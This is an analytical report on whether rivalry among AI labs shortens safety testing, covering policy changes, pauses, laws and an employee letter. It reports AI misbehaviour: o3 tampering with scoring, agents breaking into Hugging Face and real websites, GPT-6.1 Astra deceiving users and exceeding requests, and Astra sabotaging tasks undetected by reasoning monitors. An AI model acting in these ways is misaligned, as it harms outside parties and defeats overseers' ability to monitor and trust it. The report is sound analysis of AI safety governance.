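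By METR's own account, it had less time with GPT-4.5 than with o3 two months later. The figures also measure different things, so they can't be used to calculate how much testing OpenAI gave up. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI describes outside assessments of the model's ability to work alone, deceive people, evade oversight, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. The range of tests is wide, but a lab can add tests while giving each tester less time.

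### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI changed its written rules in the same month. Its Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what safeguards it must have before release. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if it first confirmed that the risk had really changed, announced the adjustment publicly, checked that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

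OpenAI's reasoning was that strict safeguards on one model achieve little when people can get the same dangerous help from another. Some invented figures show when this holds. Suppose that a rival's safeguards stop 50% of attempts at misuse and OpenAI's stop 95%. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards until they stopped 60%, they would still be more protective than the rival's. Now suppose that an attacker tries both models, and that failing with one makes no difference to the chance of success with the other. The attacker's overall chance of success rises from

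1 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 52.5% to 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70%.

If OpenAI's safeguards after the change still stop every attempt that the rival's would stop, the attacker gains nothing by also trying OpenAI's model, and the chance stays at 50%. The condition about overall risk therefore matters most, and OpenAI would judge for itself whether it met that condition, probably while losing customers to the rival.

OpenAI released o3 the day after it published the new framework. It did not need the clause, because it judged o3 to be below the "High" level of danger in all three categories it tracked. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the same revision dropped mass manipulation and disinformation from the critical risks OpenAI would test for before release. OpenAI planned to deal with them through its terms of use and monitoring instead. The change removed some testing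 immediately, but OpenAI did not attribute it to rivals.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it narrowed the conditions under which it would delay developing or releasing a model that might be catastrophically dangerous. Its earlier policy had committed it to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the company's new promise to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping while competitors carried on would not help anyone.

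Anthropic's revised rules make how careful it will be depend partly on its position in the race. Its promise to delay applies only while it is well ahead, when delay would hurt it least. If three labs are within two months of each other and all adopt this rule, none has to delay, however dangerous their models are. A lab also has to estimate its lead without seeing what its rivals have built in private. The revision changed what Anthropic would do if tests went badly, but it does not show that the company ran fewer tests.

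Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives". He found Anthropic's case the most striking because the company had talked so much about safety. But competition did not decide everything Anthropic did that month. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by cutting its use of them. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply models for classified networks. Anthropic lost this business to a rival shortly after weakening a different principle, partly because of its rivals. The refusal also benefited Anthropic, as its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts.

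### OpenAI's code red

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which outperformed its rivals' models. About two weeks later Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT. He postponed work on advertising and on assistants for shopping and health. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, on December 11.

The cause is unusually clear in this case, because Gemini prompted the order. Most of what OpenAI sacrificed was fairly clearly not safety work, as the projects Altman postponed were commercial. Criddle (2026), in *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, reported in February that the company had also moved resources from experimental research to the models behind ChatGPT, according to ten current and former employees. OpenAI's head of research replied that long-term research still received most of the company's computing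 power. Some alignment research is experimental and long-term, so it could have suffered too, but the employees' main complaint was about research in general.

OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team the same month, after 16 months, and gave its leader the title of "chief futurist". The Next Web places this in a longer series of closures and departures. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which was to work out how to control AI more capable than people. It dissolved that team in May 2024, when Leike and his co-leader left. In October 2024 it dissolved another team, which studied how ready the world was for advanced AI. Heidecke has since left too, during a reorganisation meant to give safety work a "more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

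Reorganisations of safety teams are hard to interpret, because a company that dissolves a team may be ending the work or moving the same people closer to the products they are supposed to make safe. The number of people and the amount of computing power devoted to safety would be better measures. OpenAI's unkept promise to its Superalignment team is therefore more informative than the reorganisations. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured at the time, and Fortune reported in 2024 that the team had never received it.

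Competition can also lead people to work longer hours instead of cutting work. A Google DeepMind engineer told Nolan in August 2026 that colleagues were pushing themselves very hard "because it is a race", and reported working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Exhausted people make mistakes, including in safety tests, and a record of which tests a lab completed would not show those mistakes.

### "The time for trial and error is over"

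David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic on October 3. In three and a half years at the company, he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

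Few people were in a better position to know than Robinson, who had to turn the results of a dozen launches into public documents. The Post's sources in 2024 were describing one launch, and an outside tester sees only part of the process. Robinson also made his criticism under his own name.

Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches for problems and then improves its safeguards. In passages quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. He gave the example of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and asked readers to imagine similar agents locking up hospital computer systems, as ransomware gangs do. According to The News International's *OpenAI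 safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he argued that labs should work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with backup systems that keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He thought new laws alone would not be enough.

Only part of this complaint is about racing. A lab with no competitors could also rely on trial and error, and it would have periodic failures too. Rivals make the problem worse by leaving staff less time between launches to learn from the last failure. The passages reporters quoted describe a culture of haste, but they do not identify a test that OpenAI cut short because of a particular rival.

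An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It had recently done both. This shows that OpenAI sometimes slows down, but it doesn't address Robinson's criticism that the company's usual pace leaves too little room for care.

Staff at both leading labs had made similar criticisms a month earlier. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,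 wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer".

People who resign in protest are not representative of all employees, and those who stay have salaries and shares to protect. The statements by Hubinger and Pachocki are more persuasive because both still worked for the companies they were worried about. But they mostly said that AI work is moving too fast for what anyone knows about controlling AI, which could be true even if no lab had ever shortened a safety test.

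Pachocki also gave a reason for speed other than finishing first. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he said the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to build defences against other AI systems, but added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". An executive can believe this argument and also want to beat Google, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed to a launch date.

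### Would the labs have hurried anyway?

The table separates what the labs have said about their reasons from what their rivals were doing at the time.

| Change | Lab's own explanation | Rival event |
|---|---|---|
| Google's faster reviews before Bard | Part of its response to ChatGPT | ChatGPT, about two months earlier |
| OpenAI's one week of tests for GPT-4o | One week was enough | Google's conference, one day after the launch |
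| OpenAI's shorter tests for o3 | Automation | DeepSeek's model, three months earlier |
| Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | The release was experimental | Several launches in the previous three months |
| OpenAI's clause about rivals' releases | A rival's release could change the risk | No single event |
| OpenAI's code red | Gemini 3 | Gemini 3, about two weeks earlier |
| Anthropic's narrower promise to delay | Stopping alone would not help | No single event |

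The labs openly cite competition when they discuss their launches, staffing and promises. Apart from Google's plan in 2023, they do not link it to shorter tests. The evidence for that link comes mainly from anonymous staff and from timing. Timing is weak evidence because some competitor has nearly always just released something, so almost any change in a lab's testing would follow a rival's launch by a few weeks, whatever its cause.

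Frequent releases could shorten testing even if no lab decides to cut it. Robinson's 12 launches in three and a half years average about one every three and a half months, which leaves no room for six months of testing on each model unless the tests overlap. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, shorter tests may be reasonable, because most of the earlier findings still apply. But many small steps could add up to a large increase in capability that nobody has tested thoroughly. Competition probably makes releases more frequent, as Google's head of product said of Gemini, but so do customer demand for improvements and rapid advances in the technology.

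The labs' lobbying is a reason to doubt that rivalry fully explains any cuts to safety work. A company that tested less only because it feared falling behind should welcome a rule that made all its competitors test more. But Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. Tegmark also blames the companies for the race, because they resisted turning their voluntary commitments into law. A lab might still sincerely object to a badly written bill, or fear that it would not bind Chinese competitors. But opposition to shared rules suggests that some labs also dislike the cost of testing, which they would dislike even without rivals.

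The evidence so far consists of a few figures for how long testing took, most of them for one company. Labs could provide better evidence without much difficulty by publishing the dates each test of a model began and ended, and listing any planned tests they didn't run. Outsiders could then check whether testing shrinks when a competitor is about to launch. They could also compare launches in crowded months with launches in quiet ones, much as Hill and Stein compared proteins with many and few rivals.

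Google and OpenAI hurried to release products, and the two revised policies concern what a lab may develop or release. None of these cases was a race for a patent or scientific credit. The late safety reports are especially hard to explain as a race for credit, because a lab that wanted credit for a report would publish it early, and Google and OpenAI published theirs after releasing the models.

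### Has a shortened test hurt anyone?

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in California over his conversations with ChatGPT, which was running on GPT-4o. They allege that Altman brought forward GPT-4o's launch to beat Google's announcement, and that this reduced months of planned safety testing to a week. This is the most direct claim that a lab cut safety work to keep up with a rival. OpenAI has denied responsibility, arguing in court that the teenager had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had repeatedly directed him to sources of help.

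Evidence that OpenAI rushed its tests would not be enough to connect them with the death. The tests that staff described to the Post were about weapons and cyberattacks, and another month of them might have revealed nothing about how the model responds to a distressed teenager over months of conversation. The family's claim is more plausible if the same deadline also shortened other tests, and if OpenAI would have acted on the results. Establishing either point would take evidence from internal documents, beyond the allegation itself.

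A clearer failure of testing came in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o so flattering that it encouraged harmful ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it went ahead because other tests and user trials looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured flattery. More time might have helped the testers make their case, but OpenAI chose to disregard their warning, and it did not say that a rival had influenced the choice.

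Longer testing protects people only if the lab is willing to delay a release when the results are bad, as the o3 tests illustrate. In 15 days, METR found that the model tried to cheat in about 1% of its attempts at tasks. In one task, where it had to make software run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments. OpenAI published these findings when it released the model. METR did not think that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, so the release may well have been right, but METR also warned that testing a model's abilities before release is not enough to manage the risk.

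The attack on Hugging Face damaged an outside company, but nobody has traced it to a test that OpenAI cut short. If haste contributed, it probably affected how OpenAI built and monitored the environment meant to contain the agents, which is safety work that a lab has to finish before testing starts.

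## When have AI labs slowed down despite competition?

OpenAI delayed its most capable model in August 2026 and cancelled another in September, although its rivals had not agreed to wait. These decisions are evidence against the claim that competition forces labs to cut safety work.

### Four weeks for Astra

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, after its agents broke into other companies' systems during a test in July 2026. Reinforcement learning is a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, and acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, the company had never before paused development over safety.

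On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached the "Critical" level. It stopped any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules, more than three weeks before further tests confirmed that Astra had reached that level.

| What OpenAI held back | For how long | What followed |
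|---|---|---|
| Training of models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale training under stricter controls |
| Its largest planned training run | At least ten days, until August 28 | Probably the model that solved Navier–Stokes |
| GPT-6 Astra | At most 27 days, until September 3 | Release to selected organisations, then to paying customers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days after the cancellation |

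The figure for GPT-6 Astra is a maximum because OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders don't know how long the model was delayed. Even when it released the model, OpenAI gave the most powerful hacking functions only to a small group of trusted testers, Axios reported in *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026).

Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a test based on the July break-in. Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of attempts and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI attributed the improvement in alignment partly to long-running projects, so the delay can't explain all of it.

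OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. A lab could recover from a single two-week pause, but it has to pay for monitoring every time it trains or tests a model. A rival that skips monitoring can spend that money on moving faster.

### Anthropic carries on

A week after OpenAI's announcement about Astra, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". But it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

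Anthropic warned in its safety policy, which it had loosened in February, that if one developer paused while less careful ones went ahead, the result could be "a world that is less safe" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

Anthropic's own report contained some bad news about its safeguards. During testing, its models accidentally had internet access on 141,006 occasions and hacked real websites three times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that nobody noticed until the events at OpenAI prompted a review. He was still slightly reassured, because Anthropic had disclosed many failures that it could have kept quiet about.

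The report also revealed an unreleased model, "Model 2", which was somewhat more capable than anything Anthropic sold. Withholding it may not have been restraint, since Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains experimental models it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding and other work, so withholding it from customers did not stop it from speeding up the company's research. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements in ability.

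The two companies may have differed less than their announcements suggest. Nolan (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, that both had taken steps to pause training while they investigated their incidents. Nolan's report is consistent with Axios' account if Anthropic paused some training without slowing down overall.

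### The model OpenAI cancelled

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had done more than people asked without checking with them. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI had expected a major improvement in the model's ability to work without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

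OpenAI kept releasing other models. GPT-6 Sol and Luna had come out the week before the cancellation, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra, which offered similar abilities at a lower price, also came out that autumn. On November 17 OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. By OpenAI's figures, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Customers therefore got a better flagship model 17 to 47 days later than OpenAI had planned, depending on when in October it would have launched GPT-6.1 Astra.

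*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that when early testers complained about GPT-6.2, OpenAI suggested that some had missed improvements made shortly before the launch. Changes that late leave outsiders little time to test the version that customers will use.

### Earlier delays

OpenAI spent six months on GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, but it faced less competition for much of that time. ChatGPT came out partway through those six months, and Google declared its "code red" only after that.

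Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it that year. The company later said that it had chosen to use the model for safety research, and that it began offering Claude to the public in 2023 because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic gave up a chance to be first, which is good evidence that it was sincere. But it held back only until rivals had narrowed the gap, so the episode also fits the argument that competition pushes labs to release their models.

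OpenAI slowed down under heavier competition in July 2025. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reported that Sam Altman had postponed the launch of a model that anyone could download, for more safety tests. It was the second delay that summer. The Chinese company Moonshot launched a competing open model, Kimi K2, on the same day, according to Samaa TV. OpenAI released its model about three and a half weeks later. It had an unusually strong reason to wait, since a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

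In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability. The company released a version with more safeguards to the public in June. One of its product managers told Axios that Anthropic had been "deliberately more conservative" with that launch.

### Why a competitor might be careful

A company can lose customers by being careless. Customers notice faults like GPT-6.1 Astra's, because a business can hardly leave an agent to work alone if it hides what it has done or uses apps without permission. Customers also complain quickly. Within a day of GPT-6.2's launch, Keverenge reported that the models sometimes got stuck in loops or stopped before finishing a job.

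But customers mainly want a model that is safe for them. An accounting firm may be very happy with a model that could also help a criminal attack a hospital. Customers may dislike safeguards that protect other people, and OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

A public failure costs an AI lab money even when the victim is someone else. Experts told Forlini that investigating the July break-in probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing. That is very little for a company hoping to sell shares at a valuation above $1 trillion, but the lost weeks of training may well have cost more. Nolan notes that OpenAI and Anthropic would both have to describe their risks to investors before going public. Another break-in just before the sale could lower the share price, but so could a disappointing model.

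Legal liability should also make a lab more careful. The lawsuit over GPT-4o shows that people are willing to sue, but it doesn't show that the threat has ever delayed a release. OpenAI's posts about the August delay don't mention lawsuits, though a company worried about being sued would have good reason not to say so. Drug companies' caution is more encouraging, but strict regulation may explain much of it.

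Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. The company had recently lost its head of ethics and three people who had led safety work. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

Quitting can mean giving up a lot of money, which weakens the threat to quit because companies know that few people will do it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, two months before he would have gained full ownership of any of his shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

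Regulation was a real threat in August. Members of Congress were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to a news report on the website of Rep. Lieu of California, and the Trump administration was designing a process for evaluating models before release. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it would delay Astra, possibly to head off stricter rules. But the administration also encouraged speed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China would not, Axios reported.

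OpenAI gave a simpler reason for slowing Astra: its own rules required it. It first published those rules, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, long before any model came near the Critical level. People may agree more easily on a limit before anyone knows which product it will delay. A company can still rewrite such a rule, and OpenAI said in August that it was revising this one.

### The race to the top

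Anthropic's leaders have long believed that a careful company can make the whole industry safer by competing at the frontier. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, calls this a "race to the top". In this view, a lab with one of the best models can show that a company can have strong safeguards and still succeed commercially. Customers, governments and prospective employees then expect the same of its rivals, which have to adopt similar safeguards. If the careful lab stays out, the race continues and the lab has much less influence over it.

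Anthropic set out the benefits of its position in the August report. According to Mowshowitz, these included its restricted release of Mythos Preview, its support for state safety laws and the information it publishes about its models. Anthropic concluded that the benefits outweighed the harm of advancing the technology.

The rule that delayed Astra may be an example of the race to the top. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed three months later. OpenAI might have written something similar anyway, but Anthropic had shown that a competitive company could publish such a policy. By August 2026, Anthropic had loosened its promise to pause, while OpenAI was acting on its own rule.

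Rivals can copy a leading lab's technology as well as its precautions. Anthropic acknowledged in the August report that it speeds up AI development elsewhere. Other companies train models on Claude's outputs, use Claude in their research and learn from Anthropic's discoveries, and Anthropic's success attracts more investment to the industry. Mowshowitz added that companies push harder when they are behind, and thought Anthropic's lead was making OpenAI in particular do so.

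Whether a careful lab makes the race safer by joining depends on how much its arrival makes everyone hurry and how much the other labs copy its precautions. As an invented example, suppose three labs are equally likely to win, and each has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it wins. A fourth lab joins with a 10% risk and the same chance of winning as the others, which lowers the average risk to 17.5%. If its arrival makes everyone hurry, and this raises each lab's risk by more than a seventh, the race becomes more dangerous than before. But if the other three copy enough of its precautions to lower their own risk to 15%, the average falls to 13.75%, and hurrying would have to raise each lab's risk by more than 45% to cancel the benefit.

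Nobody has measured either effect for real labs. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing its participation helps, but he also thought several of its claims had some merit.

### Should careful people leave?

Coxon had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he said both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. Nolan reports that Coxon thinks Anthropic's staff understand the danger well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they expect every rival to be less responsible.

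Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and was speaking for himself, agreed that companies keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors. This fear can sustain a race even if everyone is sincere. If two labs each think the other would be the more dangerous winner, at least one of them is wrong, but both will hurry.

On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, addressed the labs' employees in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the claims that America must beat China and that one American company must beat another, because he thought none of them was prepared to build AI safely.

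Bengio accepted that employees have reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He also has a stake in their decision, since he wants them to join organisations like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to develop safer AI. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

If many safety-minded researchers took his advice and left together, the labs might have to slow down because they would lose people they need. If only a few leave, the labs may replace them with people who worry less. Those who leave also lose the chance to object from inside, as Jakub Pachocki did at OpenAI. Coxon's post about his resignation was viewed more than 115 million times within days, but later departures may attract less attention.

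### Does a month's delay refute the argument?

These cases refute the strongest version of the argument, that competition leaves a lab no choice. OpenAI paused training and held back its best model while Anthropic, one of its closest rivals, said it did not need to pause.

OpenAI's reasons for caution fit the weaker version, in which a lab neglects harm that falls on others. In the invented example at the beginning, a lab skipped a four-week test because it expected to bear only a tenth of the damage from an accident. OpenAI had just learned that an accident could stop its research for weeks, drive away staff and draw attention from Congress. The danger was also easy to see because its agents had already broken into real companies. A selfish company might well wait four weeks under those conditions.

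The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain this way, because the model had not caused a public scandal and OpenAI acted on its own test results. A model that deceives its users is also a poor product, so the company may have been protecting its sales as well as the public. Outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered when both would lead to the same decision. A better test of a lab's commitment to safety would be its decision about a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people.

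OpenAI also gave up only a few weeks, and none of these cases shows what it would do if making a model safe took a year and a rival was about to release a better one. Its caution did not last long in every part of the company. The rumour that prompted its Navier–Stokes effort came only four days after it restarted its largest training run.

OpenAI was less cautious about a more uncertain danger. It relies on monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to sabotage certain tasks, it could sometimes do so without alerting the monitors. OpenAI released Astra the same day it published the overview and said that it was still investigating.

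OpenAI may have been right not to delay Astra. Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions in other tests, and its worst results came from tests in which people had told it to misbehave. But if models gradually become harder to monitor, the harm may come years later, from another company's model, and affect people who never used Astra. Waiting would have put only OpenAI at a disadvantage, while most of the benefit would have gone to others.

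## What would weaken the pressure to be first?

The argument about racing depends on several premises all being true, so a reform could weaken it by undermining just one. Some proposals would reduce the reward for coming first. Others would stop labs from gaining time by skipping safety work, slow all the labs together, or change who competes.

### Credit for coming second

Some journals already publish papers whose findings another team published first. Since 2018, *PLOS Biology* has considered such papers if the second team submits within six months of the first team's publication. *The EMBO Journal* does not reject a paper because a rival publishes similar findings while the paper is under review.

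Letting researchers earn full credit up to six months after a rival publishes makes a large difference in the stopping model described earlier. The researcher with the most competition stopped after 2.3 months, when the quality of her work was 0.44. With the six-month allowance, she would work for six months and reach 0.78. If she also kept up with her rivals' papers, she could keep working until one of them published and then take up to six more months.

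Hill and Stein's data suggest that journals have a lot of influence over how much credit a losing paper gets, since most of the citation penalty for losing a race disappeared among papers in the same journal. Journals cannot guarantee full credit, because readers decide which paper to cite, but getting losing papers into better journals might remove much of the penalty. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, since the losing papers that reached a top journal were probably better than the rest. Scientists also greatly overestimate the penalty, so journals could help by publishing the real figures.

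Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021) modelled reforms of this kind in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*. In their simulation, scientists choose how much data to collect, and the habits of the most successful ones spread. When only the first result earns a reward, the population shifts towards small, unreliable studies. Giving more credit for the second result slows this shift.

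Increasing the preparation time each study requires would also weaken the pressure to be first. If a study takes one day per observation and needs no preparation, cutting the sample from 100 to 50 halves its length. If every study first needs 100 days of preparation, the same cut shortens it by only a quarter, so cutting corners saves proportionally less time. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan warned that faster journal decisions could increase the pressure unless journals also protected researchers who lost the race. A simulation can show that these reforms make sense in principle, but not how large their effects would be in a real field.

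Teams that finish together can also share credit by publishing jointly, as Darwin and Wallace did. This works only if they agree on what each has done. OpenAI offered Buckmaster and Alpöge a joint announcement in September 2026, but the talks broke down over who would be named as an author of which proof.

### Why these reforms barely reach frontier labs

Journal policies could help academics who work on AI, but they would hardly affect a company that announces results on its own website and holds back its most valuable papers.

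Patent reforms would also change little for most frontier labs, which own few patents and compete mainly over releases. Where patents do matter, filing early and releasing later protects an inventor during testing, and a defensive pledge lets the losers of a patent race use the invention too.

The equivalent reform for products would make it easier for customers to switch companies, for example by letting them take their data and settings with them. An early release would then bring less lasting business. In Gan's model, the race becomes much safer when the commercial prize depends less on arriving early. But easy switching could also make labs more anxious, because a lab that falls behind for a month would lose customers sooner.

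### Rules on testing and disclosure

A law can weaken the second premise by requiring every lab to do the same safety work. Labs would then have to break the law to save time by skipping a required test. How much such a law helps depends largely on whether it requires labs to finish specific work before release or only to describe what they have done.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires AI developers to describe their safety work. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. If the law had been in force in 2025, Google would probably have had to publish a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch instead of three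 weeks later.

The law also requires a company to follow its own framework, so a company that promises a test and skips it can face a penalty. But the company decides what to promise. A company under pressure from rivals can therefore legally weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban.

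The European Union's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce the risks they find. Felstead notes that such rules raise the minimum standard for all providers in a coordinated way. The Act sets no minimum length for the evaluation, so a week of automated tests might be enough. It also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover accidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

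| Rule | Minimum time before release | Minimum standard |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | None | The company's own published framework |
| RAISE Act | None | The company's own published framework |
| EU AI Act | None stated | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Up to 30 days, voluntary | None |

The executive order in the last row comes closest to setting a minimum time. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), it encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to a model 30 days before release. Earlier drafts proposed 90 days. The order might slow the race between companies, but Newsday reports that President Trump had postponed signing it because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead over other countries.

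If every lab waited 30 days, none would lose its place. Because the order is voluntary, a lab that waits can still fall a month behind one that does not. Even a compulsory wait would do little if companies treated it as a formality or rushed development to start the wait sooner.

The size of the penalty also matters. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the invented example at the beginning, skipping a test gained a lab $500 million and cost it $100 million in expected damages, so a $1 million fine would not change its decision. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. If Anthropic's revenue were $16.8 billion every quarter, as it was in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. A fine that large would deter the lab in the example if it thought the chance of paying was more than one in five.

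Publication can help even without a large fine. Customers, journalists and employees can compare a company's report with its promises, and competitors can learn whether others are still doing safety work. But readers need enough detail to tell a thorough test from a quick one, and none of the three laws requires a company to publish how long each test took.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, a post by Mowshowitz, gives the full text and lists 1,224 signatures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's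 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement, and both companies endorsed it.

Reporters often summarised the letter as saying that no lab can slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* put it that way, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* said that no single lab can risk doing so. The letter says only that each company and country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". OpenAI's pauses that summer are consistent with the letter but contradict the reporters' summary.

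*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the letter as a request for tools to use if slowing down ever becomes necessary. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which made it easier to sign. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for years, complained that the wording was too soft because "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the end of humanity, depending on the reader.

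The letter shows that many well-informed people inside the labs feel the pressure to be first, though the signers were a minority of staff. Mowshowitz quotes a count that found signatures from 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, with senior people overrepresented. Signing also did not require a company to slow down, since a lab can sincerely support a joint slowdown while racing until one begins.

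A joint slowdown would weaken the third premise, because a delay that applies to every lab does not change their order. The labs would need to be able to check on each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back only because each would notice if the other broke away, so the tools the letter requests would have to measure hidden progress as well as public releases. China would also have to take part, or American companies and officials would fear losing to it. Investors are another obstacle. Axios reported that about 40% of the value of the US stock market depended on expectations about AI.

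### An accord that leaves speed alone

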